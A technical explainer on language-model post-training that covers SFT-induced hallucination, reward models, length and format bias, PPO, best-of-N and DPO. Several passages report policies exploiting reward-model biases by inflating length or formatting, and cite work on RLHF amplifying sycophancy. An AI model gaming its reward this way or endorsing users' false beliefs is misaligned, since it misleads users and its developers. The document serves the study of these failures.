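Models seem to need very little data to learn format. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Raghavendra and colleagues in which style stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. In its own experiments on a small model, OLMo-2-1B, demonstrations of form alone were enough to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, which then improved its reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025)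 isolated the part of a finished model's behaviour that comes from restyling its choice of tokens. That part accounted for a significant share of the difference alignment training makes, particularly in safety and avoiding toxic language, but not all of it.

Lambert objects that a few thousand examples improve a narrow set of chat evaluations, and that these gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis never defines "knowledge" or "capabilities". Critics assume that a model should need few examples to show a capability it already has, so they count slow improvement as evidence against the hypothesis. A supporter could reply that some existing capabilities are hard to elicit.

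More data can improve instruction-following without improving factual accuracy. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned the base version of Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 prompts and answers from OASST1, a collection written by volunteers and other contributors online, and separately on the much larger Tülu 3 mixture. The larger set raised the share of prompts on which the model followed checkable instructions from 57.5% to 71.7%. In short biographies, however, a fact-checking program could support 36.0% of the claims with the small set and 34.4% with the large one. Because the two sets also differ in content, these results only suggest what effect size has.

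The strongest evidence that SFT can teach both format and facts comes from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. Ordinary SFT taught it 94.6% of the new answers. They then repeated the training but updated only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and froze the feed-forward layers, which earlier research links to stored facts. The model still answered 94.6% of the familiar questions in the right form, but learned only 1% of the new answers. SFT can therefore teach a format with almost no new facts, but ordinary SFT also teaches facts.

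### How a true answer can teach guessing

Suppose a reviewer is asked when a small local brewery opened, looks it up and correctly writes "1887". The base model's training data included nothing about the brewery's history.

1. The model spreads its probability over many plausible years and gives 1887 perhaps 1%. The loss on that token is 4.6, and the push towards it is close to the maximum.
2. The model cannot look anything up, and its input contains no clue to the year. Training can reduce the loss only by storing this particular fact or by making some year, stated plainly, a more likely reply to such questions.
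3. Storing one isolated fact takes many repetitions. The habit of replying with a definite year gets reinforcement from every similar demonstration.
4. A user later asks about a different brewery. The model has no information about that one either, but a definite year is now the most likely continuation, and it is probably wrong.

The model has learned to copy the reviewer's confident answer without the research behind it, though the reviewer did nothing wrong. By 2023, several people, including InstructGPT researcher John Schulman, had suggested that SFT might encourage hallucination in this way.

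### Mixing known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, with short questions about places, people and works. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they first asked it each one in ten prompts, each with four different worked examples, and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples from each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They sorted the rest by how reliably the model answered correctly.

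They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were in none of the sets. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples barely changed accuracy. By 50 epochs the model had learned every example, and the more unknown facts the set contained, the further accuracy had fallen.

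A regression summarises the pattern: accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U, in percentage points. K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, as shares of the whole training set. If unknown facts make up half the set, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about four points. The equation explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. The harm also extended to kinds of question absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could worsen answers about who founded a company.

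Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one category of fact at a time:

| Facts in the training set | All test questions, at best point | All test questions, after 50 epochs | Well-known facts, at best point | Well-known facts, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recalled | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes recalled | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Rarely recalled | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
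| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on unknown facts, the model failed on nearly half of the questions that the base model had reliably answered. It could still answer only 3.2% of the test questions about unknown facts.

The best training set contained facts the model sometimes recalled. It raised accuracy on other such facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on facts the model reliably recalled. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that SFT teaches more than format, because the format was the same in every set and only the choice of facts differed.

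These results come from one model and very short answers. Kaplan and colleagues have since found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. When they trained on an even mix of known and new facts, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when they trained on known facts only.

The overall share of unknown facts may matter less than how they are spread across subjects. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university. They gave Qwen 2.5 1.5B extra pretraining on 2,000 of these people and left out the other 1,000. When all the SFT examples of one attribute used unknown facts, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for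 people the model had learned about. A few unknown examples did much less damage when mixed with known examples of the same attribute. A set of demonstrations could therefore contain mostly familiar facts and still reduce accuracy in a specialist subject where all the answers are new to the model.

### Learned guessing or damaged memory

The brewery example describes a habit of answering without information. Kaplan and colleagues argue for a different cause, that storing a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar things. To test this, they taught Qwen 2.5 the countries of made-up places, some with names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others with random codes for names. If the problem were only a habit of guessing, both kinds of name should do equal harm. Training on a million new facts reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points when the names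 were realistic and by at most 4 when they were codes. With 10,000 facts, the researchers replaced parts of the realistic names with code, and the damage gradually shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1 as the names became less similar to real ones in the model's internal representations.

This is good evidence about facts the model used to know but much weaker evidence about facts it never knew, because Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. A model that kept all its old knowledge could still have learned to invent dates for unfamiliar breweries, and their count would not include those errors.

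A result from Becker and colleagues fits the guessing explanation better. They broke OASST1's answers into separate claims and checked which ones the base model could recall. They then built three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The base model could recall all the factual claims in the first set's answers, half of those in the second and none in the third. Asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on the first set declined 214 times, the one trained on the second 13 times and the one trained on the third 4 times. Only the first set paired answers with facts the base model could recall and refusals with facts it could not, so perhaps only the model trained on that set could learn the connection. The answers in the first set also contained more claims on average, which the researchers did not control for.

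Dang and colleagues also found that, after training on unknown facts, their model attended less to the person's name in the question and relied more on the surrounding words. The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on questions that were worded similarly but asked something different, and by 6.7 points on questions that asked the same thing in different words. These explanations are compatible, and a model that hardly uses the name in a question is in effect guessing from the question's form.

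### Filtering, refusing and protecting what the model knows

Stopping training early is the simplest remedy, and it prevented most of the harm in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. It is harder to apply to a general assistant, because performance on different tasks peaks at different points in training. It may also produce answers that raters like less, since InstructGPT's ratings kept improving well after the first epoch.

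Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were known and half unknown, the model trained on the original answers answered every test question and got 43.0% right at its best point in training. The model trained on the relabelled answers answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Longer training hardly changed the second model's results, but the first model's accuracy dropped to 38.8%.

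For longer answers, a developer can remove the unknown claims and keep the rest. Becker and colleagues compared several methods, including FLAME and UNIT-cut. FLAME replaces human answers to factual questions with the base model's own, while UNIT-cut deletes claims to which the model gives a low probability. In their method, Recall Rewrite, the base model answers five questions about each claim, with two answers sampled per question. The method keeps the claim if at least two questions get a correct answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. Another language model then rewrites the demonstration without the rejected claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains. About a fifth of the factual claims in OASST1's answers failed the test for Qwen 3 4B.

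The table gives results for 500 prompts about varied subjects (WildHalu) and 500 requests for biographies.

| Training answers | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
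| UNIT-cut | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

FLAME did not help, probably because a base model's own answers contain false claims too. Recall Rewrite produced the most accurate answers, but it refused half of the biographies and gave about half as many supported facts. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction-following. Most of those 30 asked for creative writing, where refusing makes little sense. UNIT-cut looks like the better choice for many uses, since it reduced false claims with almost no loss of true ones.

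Other remedies change the training rather than the demonstrations. *PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the ratings dataset of the same name, limits how far SFT raises a model's confidence in tokens that carry facts. Dang and colleagues put known facts at the end of training. When these made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well.

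Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from a copy of the model saved after one epoch on known facts. This reduced the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. They also tried the penalty on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Ordinary SFT on these examples lowered accuracy on known facts by only 2.6 points from the base model's, so realistic data may do much less damage than experiments where half the examples contain facts the model doesn't know. With the penalty, accuracy was 3.1 points above the base model's, and a language-model judge rated the responses slightly higher.

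Some developers already choose demonstrations with this problem in mind. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched Llama 3's instruction data to what the model had learned in pretraining. A developer has to repeat this filtering for each base model, because a fact that one model recalls easily may be new to another. Becker and colleagues therefore released separate versions of their rewritten data for Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B.

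## Turning comparisons into a score

A preference comparison covers only two of the many responses a model could write to a prompt. Reinforcement learning also needs scores for the others, which the reward model supplies.

### A language model with a single output

Developers usually build the reward model out of a language model. At each position in a text, a language model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter Llama), and its last layer converts this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The developer replaces that layer with one that has a single output, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. The model then processes a prompt and a complete response, and its output at the last position is the response's score, written r. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical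 Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual practice as training the whole network, not just the new layer.

Ouyang and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned model. They used 6-billion-parameter reward models throughout, even to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model. The smaller reward models saved computation, and they had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

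### From choices to score gaps

The training data contain choices but no scores. Developers connect the two with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that a reviewer picks A.

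For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the reviewer's actual choice:

L = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0. The loss is 0.31 if the reviewer chose A and 1.31 if the reviewer chose B. Training raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.27 if the reviewer chose A and 0.73 if the reviewer chose B, so the scores move more when the model gave the reviewer's choice a low probability.

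Only the difference between the scores appears in either formula, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 5 for an explanation of tax law and 3 for a poem therefore don't show that the explanation is better. A positive score doesn't mean that a response is good either, because the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the reviewers' demonstrations averaged 0. This arbitrariness matters little in reinforcement learning, which compares responses only with other responses to the same prompt.

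### One ranking, up to 36 comparisons

A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, because each response pairs with K − 1 others and each pair is counted once. The shortest rankings in InstructGPT's data give 6 comparisons, and the longest give 36.

These comparisons overlap heavily. If a reviewer ranks A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no information. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 different orders, so a full ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, roughly half of the 36 bits that 36 independent choices could carry.

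When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so one pass could adjust the model to the same text eight separate times. They avoided this by keeping all the comparisons from a ranking in one batch and averaging their losses. The model then processes each response once, and a single update draws on the whole ranking. This took much less computation than processing the 36 pairs separately, and the model predicted held-out comparisons much more accurately.

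### The ceiling on accuracy

Reviewers' disagreements limit how accurate a reward model can be. If every pair were equally hard and reviewers chose independently, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's reviewers would mean that each picked the majority's answer about 83.6% of the time. Those odds are 0.836 to 0.164, or 5.1 to 1, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 5.1, or about 1.63.

A well-trained reward model should learn this gap of 1.63 and no larger, which gives an average loss of 0.45. If the gap grew to 4, the average loss would rise to 0.67 because the 16% of choices that go against the majority would incur much larger losses. That is nearly as bad as giving both responses the same score, which has a loss of 0.69.

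Under these assumptions, no reward model could correctly predict one reviewer's choice more than 83.6% of the time, because even a model that always identified the majority's favourite would be wrong whenever that reviewer disagreed with the majority. The limit is lower if some pairs are harder than others. For example, the same agreement rate could arise if reviewers all agreed on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, and the limit would then be 72.6%.

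InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of the reviewers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out groups of reviewers with 69.6% accuracy. If the accuracy and reviewer-agreement figures come from comparable pairs of responses, 72.4% could be 11 points below the highest accuracy possible given how often reviewers disagree, or almost exactly at it.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

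Newer benchmarks largely avoid this ceiling by using prompts where one response is right and the others are wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users. For most prompts, the reward model scores four responses and passes if the only correct one scores highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These results are not comparable with InstructGPT's 72.4%, which is based on reviewers' actual choices between pairs of responses.

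The best model in *RewardBench 2*, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on recognising responses that stray from the request, 84.6% on factual errors and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. The factual-error score depends partly on two language models, whose combined labels determined which responses counted as accurate.

There seems to have been little progress on this benchmark since then. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) still lists the same Skywork model as the best of a few reward models that return a plain score. Its own system, which uses a general language model as the judge, reached 85.0% with one model and 82.9% with a larger one.

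Developers care about a reward model's accuracy because they expect a more accurate one to produce a better assistant. The evidence supports this well for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

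The link is much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark produced about equally good assistants. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. These came from a different line of models than the policy. For example, the reward model had started from Llama's own instruction-tuned version, while the policy was a Tülu model. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than download the reward model itself.

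Other researchers have found similarly weak links. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out a judgement and found a correlation of only 0.37 between their accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and results after RLHF. The models it compared were all between 73% and 76% accurate, and a strong correlation is hard to find in such a narrow range.

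This is partly because accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors do no harm in reinforcement learning, or even help. Its alternative measures, which give more weight to harmful errors, usually predicted the results better, though sometimes still weakly. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Two reward models can rank every pair identically and still train different policies, because larger gaps between scores push the policy harder against the KL penalty.

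A developer could check the score gaps by testing whether the probabilities they imply match how often the reward model is right. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) did this with models from RewardBench 2. Well-calibrated reward models tended to be accurate too, but some models did well on only one of the two measures.

### What a single number leaves out

A score gap does not show why reviewers disagreed. Suppose 60% of reviewers choose a brief answer over a detailed one. The brief answer ends up 0.41 ahead whether everyone finds the two nearly equal or two camps have strong and opposite tastes. Reinforcement learning then favours brief answers for all users, including those who strongly prefer detail, because the reward model isn't given any information about who is asking. Researchers have begun to test for this problem. *RMGAP* (2026) measures how well reward models generalise across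 diverse preferences, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests them on individual users' preferences.

Scores also cannot represent preferences that go in a circle. Imagine three reviewers who each rank three responses:

- Ana ranks A first, then B, then C.
- Ben ranks B first, then C, then A.
- Carla ranks C first, then A, then B.

Two of the three reviewers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three responses have the same score, so the reward model would predict even odds for every pair, although two of the three reviewers agree on each one. This cycle arises even though each reviewer is consistent. One person can also have circular preferences, for instance by judging one pair on accuracy and another on tone, but InstructGPT's reviewers could not record this because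 they had to put all the responses in a single order.

Finally, the score combines qualities that a developer might want to keep separate. One response about a medicine could be accurate but curt, and another could be friendly but vague about the dose. If reviewers choose each half the time, both get the same score. The reward model has in effect learned how much friendliness makes up for a loss of accuracy, based on whichever comparisons happened to be in the data. Nobody chose that trade-off, and it is hard to determine from the finished model.

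### How length gets into the score

A reward model can use anything that helps predict reviewers' choices, whether or not it is a reason for those choices. If longer responses win 60% of comparisons, a model with no other information will do best by scoring the longer one 0.41 higher. Sometimes this is reasonable, since longer answers may contain more information. But counting words is much easier than checking facts, so the reward model may rely on length more than the reviewers did.

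Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how strongly reward models' scores correlate with response length. They used Llama 7B and three datasets: human judgements of long answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and artificially generated preferences in conversations (RLCD). The longer response was preferred in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of comparisons respectively, so the preference for length was not very strong in any dataset. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between the reward models' scores and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

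Singhal and colleagues studied how reward models came to rely on length during training. On most comparisons, the models never became confident either way. Those they predicted confidently were mostly ones where the longer response had been preferred, and most of their confident mistakes came from picking the longer response. A small set of easy examples seems to have taught the models to rely on length.

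Reinforcement learning passed this on to the policy. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 tokens to 230. When Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the increase in reward remained. The figure was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack, where responses were already close to the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded responses only for being close to a target length. The resulting policies beat the SFT model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. Language models judged the responses and may have favoured longer ones, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy averaged only 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight SFT responses gave 141 tokens and won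 just 48% of the time. They suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach its target. A good win rate after RLHF is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned much about quality.

Formatting can affect scores in the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that reward models exploit. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026) and found that scores also depended on the correct answer's position in a list of options. Scores were weakly correlated with how much a response resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations were around 0.1 on average and between 0.2 and 0.4 in magnitude for some. This may partly explain why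 reward models work better with policies from their own line of models.

### Corrections and overcorrections

One remedy is to balance the data so that longer responses win no more often than shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues also tried adding artificial comparisons in which a response that reviewers had rejected beats a good response to some other prompt. Length does little to predict the winner of these comparisons, so the reward model has to learn whether a response fits its prompt. The table shows each reward model's accuracy and the correlation of its scores with length.

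| Dataset | Standard: accuracy | Standard: correlation | Balanced: accuracy | Balanced: correlation | Artificial comparisons: accuracy | Artificial comparisons: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 | 62.5% | 0.35 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 72.6% | 0.37 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 | 80.0% | 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets but lowered accuracy by seven to nine points on all three, and on WebGPT it left the reward model barely better than chance. Accuracy may not be the right test, though. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote much shorter responses than the standard policy and still beat it 57% of the time. The artificial comparisons roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT, reduced it less on the other datasets, and did not lower accuracy on any of them.

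Developers have since tried many other corrections. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes one, ODIN, which trains separate scores for quality and length, then discards the length score before reinforcement learning.

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. For each of a set of school maths problems, Fein and colleagues collected a correct solution of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180 and a padded version of the correct one of about 480. An older reward model, built on a small network called DeBERTa, could not tell the short correct solutions from the wrong ones but usually scored the padded correct ones above the wrong ones. Several leading models from 2025, whose developers had selected training data to discourage wordiness, more often scored the wrong solution above the correct one when the correct one was padded. But these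 models don't all penalise length everywhere, since the top Skywork model's scores still rose slightly with length on RewardBench 2's more varied responses.

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models for length bias without retraining them. They averaged a model's internal numbers over padded solutions and over concise ones, took the difference as the direction that represents length, and removed that component before the last layer computed the score. When each reward model then picked the best of 64 solutions to a maths problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, so the method is an easy way to reduce the bias but doesn't make the reward model much better.

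How researchers measure the bias matters too. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that fits a single curve of score against length for all prompts. Across all responses to a standard set of prompts, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But scores for different prompts aren't comparable, and a policy only benefits from differences between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before.

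A correction can also work as intended and still make the assistant worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with the top Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. With the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The same training without the penalty changed neither trivia accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers expect such side effects because hedging takes extra words, which the penalty discourages.

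A benchmark of fixed responses would not have revealed this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a benchmark can always distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that replaces it with another, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response. They recommend training a policy with the corrected reward model, or at least sampling with it, and then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting responses. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had been tested for its effect on confidence in this way.

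## Training the model to score well

A reward model can score any response, and reinforcement learning uses these scores to change the language model. The language model changes through many small updates, each based on responses it has just written.

### One update, step by step

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in early RLHF. One update might go like this (the numbers are invented):

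1. The training software draws a prompt, such as a request to explain inflation to a child.
2. The policy writes a response, sampling one token at a time as it would for a user.
3. The reward model gives the response a score of 1.5.
4. The software compares the response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. Suppose the policy is 148 times as likely to write it. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so with β at 0.1 the KL penalty is 0.5, which leaves a reward of 1.0.
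5. Another network, the value model, has predicted a reward of 0.7 for this prompt. The response did 0.3 better than expected, and this difference is its advantage.
6. Because the advantage is positive, the software adjusts the policy to make the response's tokens slightly more probable. If the value model had predicted 1.4, the advantage would have been −0.4 and the same response would have become less probable.

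The value model's prediction matters because the zero point of reward scores is arbitrary. If every response to some prompt scores about 5, an update based on the raw score would raise the probability of whatever the policy wrote, and differences in quality would emerge only after many samples. Ouyang and colleagues started their value model from a copy of the reward model.

The penalty for a single response can also be negative, so the response gets a small bonus if the reference model is more likely than the policy to write it. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the two models' probability ratio, averaged over many of the policy's responses, and it is never below zero.

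An update only changes how likely the policy is to repeat the responses it generated. It doesn't provide a better response to imitate, so the policy has to generate good responses at least occasionally before training can reinforce them. This is one reason why, as Lambert notes, effective RLHF needs a strong starting model.

### Clipping

Generating responses is slow, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. After the first few, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the responses, and they become a less reliable guide to how it should change. PPO therefore limits how much it can gain from changing any token's probability. Let ρ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of:

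min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function replaces a value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. A common choice for ε is 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, the formula stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, it stops rewarding decreases once the probability reaches 0.08. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped values ensures that clipping doesn't block the correction when a probability has moved in the wrong direction. For example, if the probability of a token with a positive advantage has dropped to 0.07, the unclipped value applies and the update pushes the probability back up.

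Clipping controls how much the policy changes with each batch, but each new batch starts from the latest policy, so many small changes can still take it far from the reference model. The KL penalty discourages that drift.

PPO takes a lot of computing power because the policy keeps generating new text during training and the software also needs the reference, reward and value models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists several newer algorithms that drop the value model, including RLOO and GRPO. These sample several responses to the same prompt and compare each response's reward with the group's rewards.

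### The ideal policy

Across all prompts and responses, the training tries to maximise:

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. If the policy could give every response whatever probability it liked, the best choice would be:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective into β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy doesn't affect Z, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best choice.

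Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With β at 1, B's weight is 0.4 × e ≈ 1.09 against 0.6 for A, so B's ideal probability is about 0.64. With β at 0.5, B's weight is 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96 and its ideal probability rises to about 0.83. The table shows the objective's value for these two policies, the unchanged reference model and a policy that always gives answer B.

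| Policy | Probability of B | KL | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ideal for β = 1 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Ideal for β = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Always B | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

At β = 1, always giving the better answer is worth less than not training at all. A smaller β makes it cheaper to move away from the reference model and so means stronger optimisation. (Some papers use β for the inverse of this quantity, so that a larger value means stronger optimisation.)

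The solution also shows how training can exaggerate a mild preference. If 60% of reviewers prefer one of two answers, the reward model should learn a score gap of 0.41. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the ideal policy at β = 1 gives the preferred answer 60% of the time, matching the reviewers. At β = 0.1, it gives that answer 98% of the time. Strong optimisation therefore tends to reduce variety even when the reward model is accurate.

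Real training only approximates this policy, because it cannot adjust the probability of one response without also changing the model's behaviour on others. The formula is still useful for proofs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), for example, use it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to work out when training makes a model more likely to endorse users' false beliefs.

### Best-of-N selection

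Best-of-N selection samples N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the language model. In the example with two answers, the best of two samples is A only if both are A, so the probability of B is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, about the same as under the ideal policy at β = 1. With four samples, it is 0.87.

Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for the general case. Assuming no ties, selection multiplies a response's original probability by N · Uᴺ⁻¹, where U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher. When N is 16, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

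The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N. This gives 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000, so each further increase in N moves the distribution less. But the compute needed for every answer rises in proportion to N. Reinforcement learning requires a lot of compute during training, but afterward the model generates only one response per answer.

### Direct preference optimisation

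Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on reviewers' comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the ideal policy. They began with the rearranged formula:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Anyone who knows the ideal policy can thus work out the rewards that would produce it. In the example at β = 1, the log probability ratios are ln(0.64/0.4) = 0.48 for B and ln(0.36/0.6) = −0.52 for A. They differ by 1, the original gap in reward.

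Z(x) is impossible to calculate in practice because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula, which links scores to reviewers' choices, uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out. Replacing the reward model's scores in its training loss with these expressions gives a loss for the policy itself:

L = −ln σ(β ln(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − β ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

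Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Each step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The step is larger when the policy's implied reward is higher for the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

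DPO removes the reward model, the value model and the need to generate responses during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single requests. But it still learns from the same comparisons, so if reviewers overlooked a false claim or favoured long answers, training pushes the policy towards such responses. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) cites analyses in which DPO exploited response length and wrong labels distorted the policy. Liu and colleagues point out that DPO also still assumes a single score per response can explain people's choices.

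Another weakness comes from the loss itself. Many comparisons have only one reviewer, so the data contain no dissenting votes. The DPO loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the responses grows, however large the gap becomes. β then does little to keep the policy near the reference model. A variant called IPO avoids this by aiming for a fixed gap and penalising larger ones.

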